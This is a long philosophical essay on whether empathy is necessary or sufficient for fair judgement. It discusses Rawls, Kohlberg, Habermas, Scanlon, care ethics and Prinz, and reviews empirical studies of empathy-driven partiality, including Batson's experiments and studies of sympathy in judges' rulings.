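The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that Rawls had misdescribed his own theory. Real people can't forget who they are. To reason as if they were in the original position, behind the veil of ignorance, they have to imagine being people very unlike themselves and care about how things would go for those people. Okin describes a cartoon in which three elderly male judges look down to find themselves heavily pregnant, and one suggests that they had better reconsider their decision. She thought that people can't develop this kind of imagination without listening carefully to others.

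A man who has never had to look after a baby may sincerely believe that a job offers equal opportunity even though its hours rule out most mothers. Okin is surely right that he needs to learn what those hours are like for mothers. A defender of Rawls can reply that the parties need only general facts and a list of primary goods, not feelings, and Rawls does distinguish between what these imaginary people would decide and how well human beings can play their part. But someone still has to work out what the general facts imply for each position.

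Her argument is about how to use the veil properly, not about whether empathy could replace it. The judges in the cartoon change their minds because they now have a stake in the decision. If they could imagine every position equally well, they would understand both the pregnant woman and the people who want to restrict her choices. But they would still need a requirement that nobody choose a rule because of their own position, and a way to choose among the rules that meet it.

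### Moral musical chairs

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to build this requirement into perspective-taking itself. For about thirty years he studied how people's moral reasoning develops, often by asking them whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town discovered the drug and charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later.

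Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they answered yes or no. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, describes a child who says that Heinz can take the drug because he asked first and didn't steal "something big". Children at the next stage recognise that Heinz might think the theft right while the druggist would not, and conclude that each person is free to pursue his own interests. They have begun to take both perspectives, but this gives them no way to settle the conflict.

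Kohlberg thought that people at the highest moral stage could settle conflicting claims by playing "moral musical chairs". Shawver (1979), in *Character and Ethics*, quotes his instructions. The decider imagines being each person involved in turn and considers what each would claim. If two claims conflict, the decider imagines those two people trading places. Anyone whose claim depends on failing to recognise the other's point of view should then drop that claim.

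Kohlberg believed that having each person imagine being the other settles the Heinz case. The druggist could not go on insisting that his profit came first if he imagined that he might be the dying woman. She could still claim the drug after imagining that she might be the druggist, because he would lose some money and she would lose her life. Kohlberg therefore concluded that Heinz should steal the drug. His decider asks which claims people could still make after changing places, whereas the spectator imagines being each person in turn and adds up their pleasures and pains.

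But some druggists would not withdraw their claim. One might say that property is sacred and that he would rather die than have someone steal for him. He could fully recognise the woman's point of view, just as Hare's fanatical creditor could imagine going to prison. To reject his claim, we have to judge that her life matters more than his property. Most of us do think so, but we may have thought so before we imagined ourselves in each person's position.

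Ann and Ben's claims are even harder to settle. Ann can imagine lying awake on Ben's side of the wall and still think it reasonable to ask for some time to play. Ben can also think it reasonable to ask for a quiet evening, even after imagining that he owns a trumpet he is never allowed to use. Since each has considered the other's position, neither has to withdraw their claim. Musical chairs would rule out a demand by Ann to play all night, but it wouldn't settle when she should stop.

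Shawver objects that recognising another person's point of view doesn't guarantee fair treatment. A druggist who vividly understood the woman's terror could use that knowledge to raise his price. Kohlberg thought that his procedure, musical chairs, would lead to roughly the same solutions as Rawls's, even though his starts from a loving attitude and Rawls's starts from egoism. Shawver disagrees, because musical chairs has nothing like Rawls's veil of ignorance to make people treat all claims equally.

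Shawver also does not accept that every mature person would want equal treatment. Some would put other people's interests before their own, an attitude he calls "responsible love". This may be admirable when one person gives way, but if Ann and Ben both do it, each will insist that the other have the evening. Shawver says that such a person must favour others' interests in order of importance, which is the order Ann and Ben's adviser is trying to find.

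Kohlberg later gave care for others a larger place. In a passage Boyd quotes in *The Character of Moral Development*, Kohlberg and his co-authors say that benevolence, with its "empathic connection with others", comes before justice. Justice is needed when people's claims conflict, and it requires "a momentary separation of individual wills". Respect for each person's rights then keeps benevolence from sacrificing one person to help another, while justice would become pointless without concern for everyone's good. This seems a sensible division of labour. Ann and Ben's adviser could use it to judge when to step back from feeling for them, but not to work out which hour would be just.

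### Must they talk to each other?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Rawls's parties all reason in the same way, so one person could work out the agreement for all of them. People who try to work out alone what others could accept may mistake their own outlook for a neutral one. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a real discussion.

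A real conversation could help Ann and Ben. Their adviser might imagine Ben's hatred of the trumpet and never guess that he likes the tunes and only minds the scales. If Ben told Ann this, she could play scales in the afternoon. Even if they found no such solution, each would have to give reasons to the other, who could answer back.

Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, use Habermas's idea to explain why Kohlberg had trouble finding people who reasoned at his highest stage. They think no individual can reason at that stage, because it consists of a discussion in which people bring their different principles together and reach an agreement. Musical chairs, like the veil of ignorance, is still one person's reasoning. Sonnert and Commons add that nobody can predict how a real discussion will change the participants' views.

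Sonnert and Commons give every participant a veto, which protects Ben from an adviser who decides for him what he could accept. But if Ann may play until they agree, she can keep playing by vetoing every proposal. If she may not, Ben can veto every proposal to keep the quiet he wants. The veto would then bring back the threat advantage that Rawls removed.

Habermas would say that this isn't genuine discussion, because Ann and Ben should be trying to understand each other and letting only good arguments move them. Sonnert and Commons agree that people have to give up "strategic" talk, which is aimed at goals they have already fixed. Real neighbours rarely manage this for long. If we ask instead what they would accept if they were more open-minded, we are again imagining the discussion rather than holding it.

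Some people also can't take part. If the noise kept Ben's baby granddaughter awake, someone would have to speak for her. Sonnert and Commons accept that in such cases people have to fall back on general principles about a person's best interests. They also admit that real discussion takes a lot of time and a society could not run entirely on it.

### Comparing complaints one by one

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. There is no veil, so the people concerned know who they are, and each asks what they could say against a principle on their own behalf. To find out whether Ben could reasonably reject a principle that lets Ann play, we compare his complaint with those other individuals would have against the alternatives, which we can do without a meeting.

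We can make this comparison roughly using the neighbours' scores. Suppose the size of a complaint is the difference between what someone gets and the most they could have got from another option.

| Evening | Ann's complaint | Ben's complaint | Larger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evening | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Short session | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No playing | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Silence does worst, because Ann would have by far the largest complaint. The other two options tie. But Scanlon offers no such formula, and he allows that a person's complaint may be stronger because they would be badly off. Ben would be left with only 1 after a full evening of trumpet, while Ann would still have 7 after a short session. So the short session is probably the best candidate for an arrangement that neither could reasonably reject. We still have to judge how much Ben's low score adds to his complaint.

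The method differs most from adding up complaints when many people are on one side. Scanlon imagines that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they added up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's agony. But no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his, so Scanlon concludes that they should rescue him immediately.

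Most people will agree about Jones, but the method has more trouble with Taurek's case, where a drug can save either David or five others, because each of the five has as strong a complaint as David. Scanlon thinks we should save the five, because if we treated the case as a tie, a person added to the larger group could object that their life had made no difference to the decision. Critics reply that this person's claim decides the case only in combination with the others' claims, so Scanlon may be relying on the number of people after all.

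He also has an answer to Hare's view that the stronger desire should win. In a 1975 article, he described a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but other people have a much stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build it. Likewise, a strong desire for quiet would not be enough to give Ben a strong complaint. He would have to say how the noise affects his life, and "I can't sleep before my shift" is a stronger complaint than "I can't bear brass". The man across town who disapproves of women playing the trumpet would have almost no complaint, because Ann's playing does nothing to him.

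### What principles may miss

Care ethicists objected that this search for principles begins in the wrong place. Carol Gilligan had worked with Kohlberg, and her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) compares two eleven-year-olds' answers about Heinz. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought there must be another way, such as a loan. If Heinz went to prison, she said, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so they should talk it over with the druggist. Amy scored lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought the scale had missed Amy's understanding that these people would have to go on living with one another after the decision.

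Amy's solution doesn't quite answer the question, since the druggist has already refused. But most quarrels are less rigid than Kohlberg's example, and neighbours have to go on living with each other. If Ben gives way this evening, Ann can make it up to him tomorrow, an option that someone who considers tonight in isolation might miss.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings goes further and rejects principles as the basis of ethics. She thinks people who rely on principles can stop attending to the person in front of them. Two cases look alike under a principle only because someone has left out their details, and the details may be what matters. A rule that allows music until nine doesn't take into account that Ben came home from a funeral today. If Ann is paying attention to him, she won't play, and she won't need to ask what neighbours in general could reject.

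Boyd thinks that critics of Kohlberg often understand principles too rigidly. He distinguishes principles from rules such as "do not steal". People use principles to compare acts that fall under conflicting rules, and they can revise a principle when the result seems wrong. A principle about consideration for neighbours could easily cover the funeral. This reply works as long as somebody notices the funeral, and Noddings is right that no principle guarantees that somebody will.

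Care ethicists have more trouble when both people need attention. Noddings recognises that the people someone cares for may have incompatible needs, but she offers no general rule for choosing between them. If Ann has an audition in the morning and Ben has come from a funeral, their adviser can listen to both with complete attention and still not know what to decide. Noddings could say that the best anyone can do is choose attentively and then try to look after whoever loses. That may often be true. But if the adviser kept choosing Ann and consoling Ben, Ben would eventually appeal to a principle by saying that it was his turn.

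### When people accept different principles

Even people who agree to look for acceptable principles may accept different ones. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the highest average utility and Rawls concluded that they would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the difference mainly to the motives each gave the people choosing. Rawls lists alternatives to his own description, including full knowledge instead of a veil of ignorance and perfect altruism instead of mutual disinterest. A theorist has to choose among these conditions before working out what the imagined people would choose, and Rawls chose the ones he considered fair.

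Rawls didn't think this made the argument circular. We can also check the principles against our firmest judgements about particular cases, and then adjust either the principles or the description of the original position until they fit together. But two careful people may start with different judgements and end up with different principles. In the preface to the revised edition of his book, Rawls concedes that his case for allowing inequalities only if they benefit the worst off is "less evident" than his case for equal liberties, and unlikely ever to be as strong.

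Sonnert and Commons argue that such conflicts can go on forever. Suppose several people have each worked out a consistent set of principles, and the sets differ. If they combine all the sets, the result will contradict itself. They could keep only what the sets have in common, or adopt the set most people prefer, or the one containing the principles people cherish most. But each of these options relies on a further principle for choosing principles, and if people disagree about that one too, they will need another.

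Voting doesn't reliably end the disagreement. Suppose three residents of Ann and Ben's building have to choose between the largest total, the largest product and priority for the worst off.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Total | Product | Worst off |
| B | Worst off | Total | Product |
| C | Product | Worst off | Total |

Two of the three prefer the total to the product, two prefer the product to priority for the worst off, and two prefer priority for the worst off to the total. If they vote on two rules first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. So they would first have to agree on the order of the votes.

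Sonnert and Commons think only real discussion can stop this regress. That would work if the discussion ended in agreement, but the participants also have to agree on who may take part, how long to talk and what happens if they can't agree.

The regress is less damaging than it looks, because people usually disagree less at each higher level. Ann and Ben may dispute the fairest hour for the music to stop, but neither could seriously propose that the taller neighbour should always win. Rawls points out that people who didn't know their own height or skin colour would have no reason to suggest such a rule. Principles are also more open to argument than wants. Ann can't argue Ben out of being tired, but she may be able to convince him that a rule he favours would be unfair to someone who worked nights.

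Rawls also expected citizens to go on disagreeing about which laws are just, so he thought they needed a constitution with fair procedures for making decisions. He accepted that any workable procedure would sometimes produce unjust laws. Ann and Ben could similarly let a residents' meeting set the hours for music. If the meeting chose nine o'clock, Ben could follow the rule while still believing that eight would have been fairer.

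## What do people do when they feel for one side and must be fair to both?

At a residents' meeting about music, Ann might describe her audition tomorrow while Ben is at work and can't describe his nights. The other residents would then have to be fair to both after feeling for only one. Psychologists have studied choices like this since the 1990s by leading people to feel for one person and then asking them to divide something between that person and others. Legal researchers have run similar experiments with sitting judges.

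### Sheri and the children ahead of her

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reported two experiments on this conflict. In the first, each participant acted as a supervisor and assigned two workers to two tasks, one more attractive than the other. Some supervisors read a message in which one worker, Participant C, described a personal trouble, and the experimenters encouraged some of these readers to feel for C. Supervisors without this encouragement tended to assign the tasks fairly. Those who felt for C were significantly more likely to give C the better task.

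In the second experiment, participants heard about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. Everyone could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more. About a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

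When the experimenters asked, even the supervisors who favoured C agreed with the other participants that favouring one worker was less fair and less moral.

This counts against the sufficiency claim as a description of how people judge. If people judged by whatever they felt most strongly, these supervisors would have approved of their own choice. Their feeling for C moved them to act, but their judgement came from somewhere else. Schopenhauer could say, and may well be right, that it came from stored compassion, because they had learned long ago how much it hurts to lose out to somebody's favourite. But he also expected fresh compassion to bring people back to their rules when their commitment weakened, and here it led the supervisors to break one.

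Slote could answer that supervisors with fully developed empathy would have felt for the other worker too. The experiment can't rule this out, because the other worker sent them no message. The children ahead of Sheri were just as anonymous. Both experiments therefore show what people do when they feel for one side, and an adviser who already feels for everyone involved might behave differently.

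Nurses and doctors face the same problem whenever one patient's story moves them more than another's. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, a discussion paper that cites these experiments, warns that a carer who shows excessive empathy to some patients can be unintentionally unjust to others, because empathy often makes people attend to one individual and forget the rest. That is probably what happens on a busy ward, and a list of the other patients might be enough to correct it. The explanation fits Batson's supervisors less well, because they knew about the other worker and favoured one anyway, even though they said the choice was unfair. People who do that need a stronger reason to be fair, not just a reminder.

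The supervisors had nothing to gain or lose from the assignment, so fairness was easy for those who felt no special concern for C. People are less reliably fair when their own interests are involved. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) describe several ways people avoid acting on moral principles they accept. They forget to think about a principle when following it would go against their interests, convince themselves that it doesn't apply, or find a way to look fair without being fair. A supervisor who could have kept the better task for himself might have treated C or the other worker badly even without empathy. The experiments therefore show that empathy for C made disinterested people less fair, but not that people are generally fairer without empathy.

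### One person or the whole group

Batson's team also studied social dilemmas, in which each member of a group has something scarce to allocate, such as money or time. Giving it to the group produces more benefit overall, but each person does better by keeping it. Economists usually treat selfishness as the threat to the group. Batson's team also let participants give to one particular member. When the experimenters had led participants to feel for that member, the participants gave that person more, and the group as a whole did worse.

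*Two Threats to the Common Good* (Batson, Ahmad and colleagues, 1999) compared this effect with the effect of selfishness. In each of two experiments, some participants chose between giving resources to the group and keeping them. Others chose between giving to the group and giving to a member for whom they felt empathy. For comparison, others chose between the group and a member for whom the experimenters had not aroused empathy. Both selfishness and empathy reduced what people gave to the group when they decided in private, but only empathy did when they decided in public.

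Batson and colleagues explain the difference by noting that society has clear sanctions against selfishness but none against altruism. Someone who pockets the group's money in front of witnesses will be ashamed, but someone who gives it to a person in trouble may expect admiration. In their example, a volunteer coordinator keeps an ineffective volunteer because she feels sorry for him, which harms the people he is supposed to help. Her colleagues would probably be quicker to call her soft-hearted than unfair. Batson and Ahmad conclude in *Empathy-induced altruism* (2009) that in some circumstances concern for one person can threaten the collective good more than self-interest does.

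These experiments, which are sometimes taken to show that empathy makes people choose wrongly, each judge the choice by a different standard. In the Sheri experiment, the children ahead of her should come first because they need help more. In a social dilemma, the group should get the resources because the total benefit is then larger. These standards can conflict when a less needy patient would benefit more. The experimenters had to choose a standard before they could count departures from it, and the participants' choices could not show whether that standard was right.

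Concern for one person can also spread to others. Batson and colleagues describe other experiments in which participants who felt for one member of a stigmatised group came to have more positive attitudes towards the whole group. The groups included people with AIDS, homeless people and even convicted murderers. Batson and colleagues also think that many of the people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe began by helping someone for whom they felt compassion, often an acquaintance, and only later developed a wider concern for justice. But the participants who came to think better of homeless people didn't have to take a bed from one homeless man to give it to another. Concern for one person seems to spread more easily when others share that person's problem than when they compete with that person for the same help.

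### Pity for the person who did wrong

In those experiments, nobody had wronged anybody. When one person has cheated another, a third party may be able to punish the cheat, compensate the victim or do both. Adam Smith expected an onlooker's sympathy to be divided in such a case.

There is some evidence that pity for an offender softens people's response, even when they are the victims. In the experiment reported in *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 participants played the victim of someone who had divided a sum 90 to 10. Each judged some splits after being led to feel for the violator, and others without that feeling. When they felt for the violator, their average rating of the split's fairness rose from 1.15 to 2.16, and their average moral outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94. Their concern also affected how appropriate they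 found it for a third party to punish the violator completely, partly or not at all.

They still rated the split low for fairness, so pity seems to have reduced their anger without persuading them that the violator had done nothing wrong. A victim who feels less angry is entitled to let the matter go, since the loss is their own, but a third party who is lenient out of pity may leave someone else uncompensated.

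If the third party can pay the victim from a separate fund, they can help the victim without hurting the offender. This may appeal to a compassionate person, though it lets the offender keep the gains. But if the money has to come from the offender, helping the victim means hurting the offender. A third party who feels for both is then in the same position as Ann and Ben's adviser, except that they can also consider who behaved badly.

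*Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* reports a similar softening among people who received unfair offers. They accepted more of these offers when the experimenters had led them to feel empathy. The effect was especially strong in people classed as "prosocial", roughly those who tend to care about other people's outcomes as well as their own. These people accepted more of the offers that left them worse off. Accepting less for yourself out of kindness is generous and much easier to justify than accepting less on behalf of somebody who isn't there.

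Other research links empathy with greater fairness. According to *Empathy and teachers' fairness behavior*, Patient and Skarlicki found that managers with little empathy treated subordinates less fairly than more empathetic managers did, and another study found that more empathetic nursing students had a stronger tendency to be fair. The suggested explanation is that empathetic people try harder to avoid unfairness because they better understand how it harms others.

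These findings don't contradict Batson's. A manager who has to tell an employee about a pay cut can treat her fairly by explaining the decision and listening to her. Empathy helps with both, and nobody else loses anything. In Batson's experiments, participants could favour one person only at another's expense. It is also hard to tell from a correlation whether empathy made the managers fair or both came from something else, such as a considerate upbringing.

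### Should judges have empathy?

American federal judges, who must decide between opposing parties, swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". Whether they should also have empathy became a political dispute in 2009, when Justice David Souter announced that he was leaving the United States Supreme Court. President Barack Obama said he wanted a successor with empathy, which he described as "understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles" and called essential to just decisions.

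*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) describes the reaction to President Obama's call for empathetic judges. Senator Charles Grassley said that a justice needed above all to be able to set aside their own feelings. "Justice is blind," he said. "Empathy is not." Senator Jeff Sessions compared an empathetic judge to an umpire who feels free to favour one team. Obama's own nominees did not defend his view. Sonia Sotomayor told the Senate that "it's not the heart that compels conclusions in cases", and Elena Kagan said the following year that it was "law all the way down".

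Obama could have meant at least two things by empathy. A judge can understand what people hope for without taking their side, but "identifying with" them sounds more like favouring them. His examples added to that impression. On another occasion he had said that judges should be able to recognise what it is like to be a teenage mother, or to be poor, African American, gay, disabled or old. Critics could fairly ask why he had not mentioned the landlord or the small employer on the other side of the case. His supporters could answer that most judges already found it easy to see things from a landlord's position.

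The law professors Susan Bandes and Thomas Colby defended judicial empathy as perspective-taking, Bandes in *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law* (2009). In their view, a judge needs to understand every party's position before applying the law. A judge who has never been poor may not realise what losing a month's benefits does to a family, and so may misjudge how serious the loss is. The same judge may also need to understand why an official with thousands of files can't hold a hearing for each one.

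Bandes and Colby's defence is a good answer to Grassley and Sessions, whose complaint is about judges who favour one side. But it also leaves the decision to the law. If judges understand both parties and then apply a statute, they use empathy to see what is at stake and the statute to decide who wins. The defence therefore supports the claim that good judging needs empathy, but not the claim that empathy is enough. Bandes and Colby need not disagree with Kagan on that second claim.

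The disagreement is greater when the law is unclear. Justice William Brennan wrote in 1988, as few judges have, that it is desirable for judges to be sensitive to their own passionate responses. He said his empathy for people on welfare helped produce *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 decision that protected them from losing their benefits improperly. People who approve of that decision may be glad he felt as he did, but a judge who felt more strongly for taxpayers could have used the same principle to support the opposite ruling.

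### The same law with different people

Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges can put aside their feelings about litigants. Between 2008 and 2013, they gave written hypothetical cases to more than 1,800 American and Canadian judges, nearly all of those attending eighteen judicial education sessions. The judges answered anonymously. Each read one of at least two versions of a case, assigned at random, and didn't know that other versions existed. In most of the experiments, the versions raised the same legal question about very different people.

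In one case, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man had forged an identification card by pasting a forged American visa into his genuine passport. In the first version, he was a father trying to earn money for a liver transplant that his nine-year-old daughter needed to survive. In the second, a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money. His reason for wanting to enter the United States had no bearing on whether he had forged a card, but 60 percent of judges ruled against the man hired by the cartel and only 44 percent ruled against the father.

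The following table gives the percentage of judges who ruled in the person's favour in this case and four others.

| Legal question | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Is a false visa in a real passport a forged identification card? | Father of a dying girl: 56% | Man working for a drug cartel: 40% |
| Can a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Accountant, 55, dying of cancer: 84% | Unemployed man, 19, with mild seizures: 54% |
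| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
| Can a bankrupt person escape a new credit card debt? | Spent it visiting a sick mother: 52% | Spent it on a spring break trip: 32% |
| Must the court exclude drugs found after a disputed drug test? | Marijuana: 56% | Heroin: 45% |

In a sixth case, judges in Minnesota, New Jersey and Ohio decided how much a polluter should pay as punishment for poisoning a swimmer. The median award was $1 million when the polluter came from the judge's own state and $1.5 million when he was from a neighbouring one. This is evidence that the judges favoured their own group.

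Experience as a judge did little to reduce the effect of sympathy. In the visa case, 54 percent of new judges ruled against the father and 67 percent against the cartel's man, compared with 40 and 56 percent of experienced judges. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana users almost identically, at 76 and 74 percent, but specialists in New York favoured the dying accountant by 81 percent to 38.

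The judges' feelings didn't overwhelm the law. Wistrich and colleagues point out that the two men with forged visas could hardly have been more different, yet the result changed by only 16 percentage points. They infer that most judges would have ruled the same way in both versions. They chose difficult legal questions and expect feelings to matter much less when the law is clear. The gap in the case of the drugs in the locker was smaller and only marginally significant, though it was larger among the judges who read about more valuable heroin and a list of contacts at a high school.

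Federal judges had a lawful way to express sympathy, because they sentenced the defendant in the visa case as well as ruling on the forgery, and American law allows a sentence to reflect a defendant's motives and history. Those who found no forgery gave the father an average of 2.9 months and the cartel's man 5.3. Those who found forgery gave them 5.2 and 7.9. The judges could have ruled alike on the legal question and used the sentence to treat the father more gently, but as a group they also let sympathy affect how they interpreted the law.

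### How much of this is empathy?

Wistrich and colleagues didn't measure how judges felt about the defendants. They assumed, reasonably, that most people would feel more for the father than for a man doing a job for a cartel. But none of the cases included a defendant about whom judges were likely to feel neutral, so we can't tell whether any judges who bent the law did so out of empathy for the father or to punish the cartel's man.

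Judges may also have responded to facts that seemed relevant. In the bankruptcy case, they had to decide whether the debt was fraudulent, and a woman who borrows to look after her mother may be more likely to intend to repay than one who borrows to buy rounds of drinks in Florida. Wistrich and colleagues accept this criticism. They also acknowledge that excluding evidence about heroin would harm society more than excluding evidence about a joint, and that this might explain the judges' rulings on that evidence better than sympathy does.

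An earlier version of the strip-search experiment didn't produce the expected result. The researchers asked 60 Ohio appellate judges whether to uphold a ruling against the jail's policy, and described the person searched either as an armed robber or as a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Of the judges who answered, 63 percent upheld the ruling when the person was the robber and 48 percent when she was the nun. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suspected that some judges disliked the protest, so the nun may not have seemed sympathetic to all of them.

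Maroney (2015), in *Why Choose?*, supports the research but objects to its framing because she considers the choice between heart and head a false one. She thinks the experiments are strong evidence that judges use the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people consult a general feeling of like or dislike instead of working through a question. In her view, they don't show what judicial emotion does more broadly.

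Jeffrey Rachlinski, one of the researchers, saw a clear example of this shortcut as a young lawyer. A judge asked him only whether his client was basically an 80-year-old widow. She was, and the judge granted her motion. The judge had apparently not tried to imagine the widow's life, let alone her opponent's. Anyone who wants judges to understand every party could condemn his decision as firmly as Grassley would.

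Maroney's distinction matters for the argument about morality because liking a person is a much cruder response than imagining their position or feeling concern for them. If the judges mostly acted on liking, their rulings are weak evidence against recommending careful empathy with everyone. They are better evidence of what people do when they have only a page to read and one person on it stands out.

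The other side in these cases was also usually an institution. The father, the marijuana users and the ferry terminal worker with drugs in his locker faced prosecutors. The student and the robber sued a city, and the people with credit card debt faced a bank. A judge could feel for the student, but a city has no feelings to share, and the prisoners and guards whom its policy might protect never appeared. So even a judge who wanted to empathise with both sides would have found it hard to empathise with the institution.

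A judge's feelings about one litigant can affect strangers who come to court years later. Wistrich and colleagues imagine two people, one likeable and one not, who bring the same claim under an unclear statute. If the likeable one comes first, the court may read the statute broadly, and everyone who brings that claim later may benefit. If the unlikeable one comes first, the court may read it narrowly, and even a likeable person may later lose as a result. They think the danger is greatest in appeal courts, whose rulings bind other judges. Hume's case for settled rules applies here too.

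Wistrich and colleagues allow that judges might be more careful in court, where they have to explain their decisions publicly, than in an anonymous questionnaire. The 1999 experiments give some reason to doubt this, since an audience restrained selfishness but not empathy. But a court of appeal, unlike that audience, expects legal reasons, and sympathy isn't one. A judge may still find a respectable legal reason for the ruling she already wanted, and Wistrich and colleagues suspect that most of their judges did this without realising it.

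### When other people come to mind

Two other versions of the strip-search experiment come closer to testing whether wider empathy would help. In these, the student or the robber sued on behalf of a class of people the jail had searched, instead of only for themselves. The legal question stayed the same, because either kind of suit challenged the policy for everyone it affected, but the judges now had a reminder of those other people.

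Support for the robber barely changed, from 50 to 51 percent, while support for the student fell from 84 to 65 percent. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, but the change was only marginally significant. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges saw the robber as a typical prisoner and the student as an unusually vulnerable one, so when they thought about the rest of the class, they pictured people more like the robber.

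Remembering the others does seem to weaken the influence of empathy for one person, as the defender of empathy on LessWrong expected. But the judges may have thought about those others without feeling anything for them. The experiment therefore supports paying attention to everyone affected, and doesn't show whether that attention has to be empathetic.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean that more judges had the right answer. When the researchers ran the experiment, federal appeal courts disagreed about such policies. The Supreme Court later ruled in *Florence v. Board of Chosen Freeholders* (2012) that jails may strip-search even people arrested for minor offences before placing them among other prisoners. By that standard, the judges who ruled for the student were wrong about the law, and so were the half who ruled for the robber. Many people will think the Court got it wrong. That argument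 is about privacy, safety and the limits of official power, which the percentages don't measure.

Wistrich and colleagues advise judges not to suppress their feelings, since trying not to think about something can make people think about it more. They recommend considering the opposite case. A judge who feels for the frightened student should ask whether the policy would look different if a violent criminal were suing. This resembles Smith's advice to view a dispute from a third person's position. Asking this should help a judge notice when she is about to give one person a better rule than another, but she still needs to decide which rule to give them both.

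Few experiments have looked at people who feel for both sides at once. Most researchers who study unfairness arouse empathy for one person to compare people who feel it with people who don't. Halperin's experiments with Israelis tested detachment instead. So there is little direct evidence about how someone in the position of Ann and Ben's adviser would behave.

A researcher could fill part of this gap by changing the Sheri experiment. Some participants would hear only from Sheri, some only from a child ahead of her on the list, some from both and some from neither. If people who heard from both left the list alone, we would know that empathy for both children had removed the distortion, but not why they left it alone. They might have decided that the other child's need was greater, or been unable to choose and kept the existing order.

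The researcher could separate these explanations by removing the list, describing the two children as equally ill, and letting participants treat one child, toss a coin or refuse to decide. People who felt for both might well choose the coin, as Taurek was inclined to. If they did, the researcher would still have to ask them why a coin seemed fair, and describing how much they felt for each child would hardly answer that question.

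## Is empathy still needed once something else decides?

Suppose the residents of Ann and Ben's building agree on a fair way to set the hours for music. A clerk who felt nothing for either neighbour could then tell Ann when to stop. Something other than empathy would be deciding, so the sufficiency claim would be false, but the necessity claim could still be true. Prinz rejects the necessity claim too. In *Against Empathy* and *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?*, both published in 2011, he argues that people can make moral judgements, learn to make them and act on them without sharing anyone's feelings. He thinks moral judgements consist of other feelings, such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, so he doesn't replace empathy with reason.

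### Judging without sharing a feeling

Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five dying patients. *Not By Empathy Alone* quotes Prinz as saying that we arguably feel more empathy in total for the five than for the one, yet we don't judge in their favour. In other examples there is nobody to empathise with. A woman whose bicycle has been stolen judges that the thief wronged her, but she doesn't empathise with herself. People also condemn acts that hurt nobody, such as consensual sex between adult siblings or damage to the grave of someone with no living relatives.

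The organ case supports the view that empathy alone is not enough for morality, since something other than the amount of empathy must explain the judgement. It is weaker evidence that morality doesn't need empathy, because people who had never imagined being the healthy man might see nothing wrong with the exchange. Victimless offences show that people can make moral judgements without empathy, but not that they judge well. Many people would say that the disgust is a mistake if nobody suffers.

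Prinz also compares the feelings involved. Someone who receives help feels grateful and the helper may feel pity, but an onlooker who approves feels admiration. If a man doesn't notice a thief picking his pocket, the onlooker is angry although the victim isn't. People can even empathise accurately with someone and still judge an act differently from them. A guest who takes the last biscuit may see that the host is delighted, share the delight, and still feel guilty for not offering the biscuit.

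He is most persuasive about justification. He says a harmful act is wrong because of the harm it does, and an onlooker's shared pain is at most a way of noticing that harm. If Ben tells Ann that the noise distresses him, she has the same reason to stop whether or not she shares his distress.

### Do anger and guilt settle conflicts?

Prinz thinks anger and guilt are less biased than empathy because people direct them at kinds of action. We can be furious about a genocide even though its victims are too many and too far away for us to share their terror. These emotions help when somebody has done something that people already condemn, but neither Ann nor Ben has. Their adviser has no reason to be angry with either of them, and may expect to feel guilty whichever they disappoint.

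Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?*, argue that the emotions Prinz prefers have the same limitations as empathy. People feel them in response to particular situations, and a single situation can arouse conflicting emotions. Prinz answers that anger may get its bias from empathy, as when people are not outraged by mass rape in a distant country because they feel little for the victims.

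Two experiments that Prinz cites in *Not By Empathy Alone* suggest that anger and guilt by themselves can misdirect people. In one, people who had watched films that made them angry recommended harsher punishments in unrelated cases. In the other, people who had given an innocent person electric shocks made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who hadn't. The results show how strongly anger and guilt move people, which is Prinz's point, but the angry viewers were harsh to people who had done nothing to provoke that anger, and the guilty callers helped a charity rather than the person they had shocked.

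To decide which distant people to help, Prinz recommends a cost–benefit analysis that balances need against feasibility, rather than consulting our anger. He thinks we would do this analysis better "with empathetic blinders on", because otherwise a screaming baby by the road may make us neglect the village ahead. So he too relies on a higher-order process when people's claims compete. The blinders would keep the baby from distracting rescuers, but the rescuers would still have to decide whether to save as many villagers as possible or begin with the worst injured.

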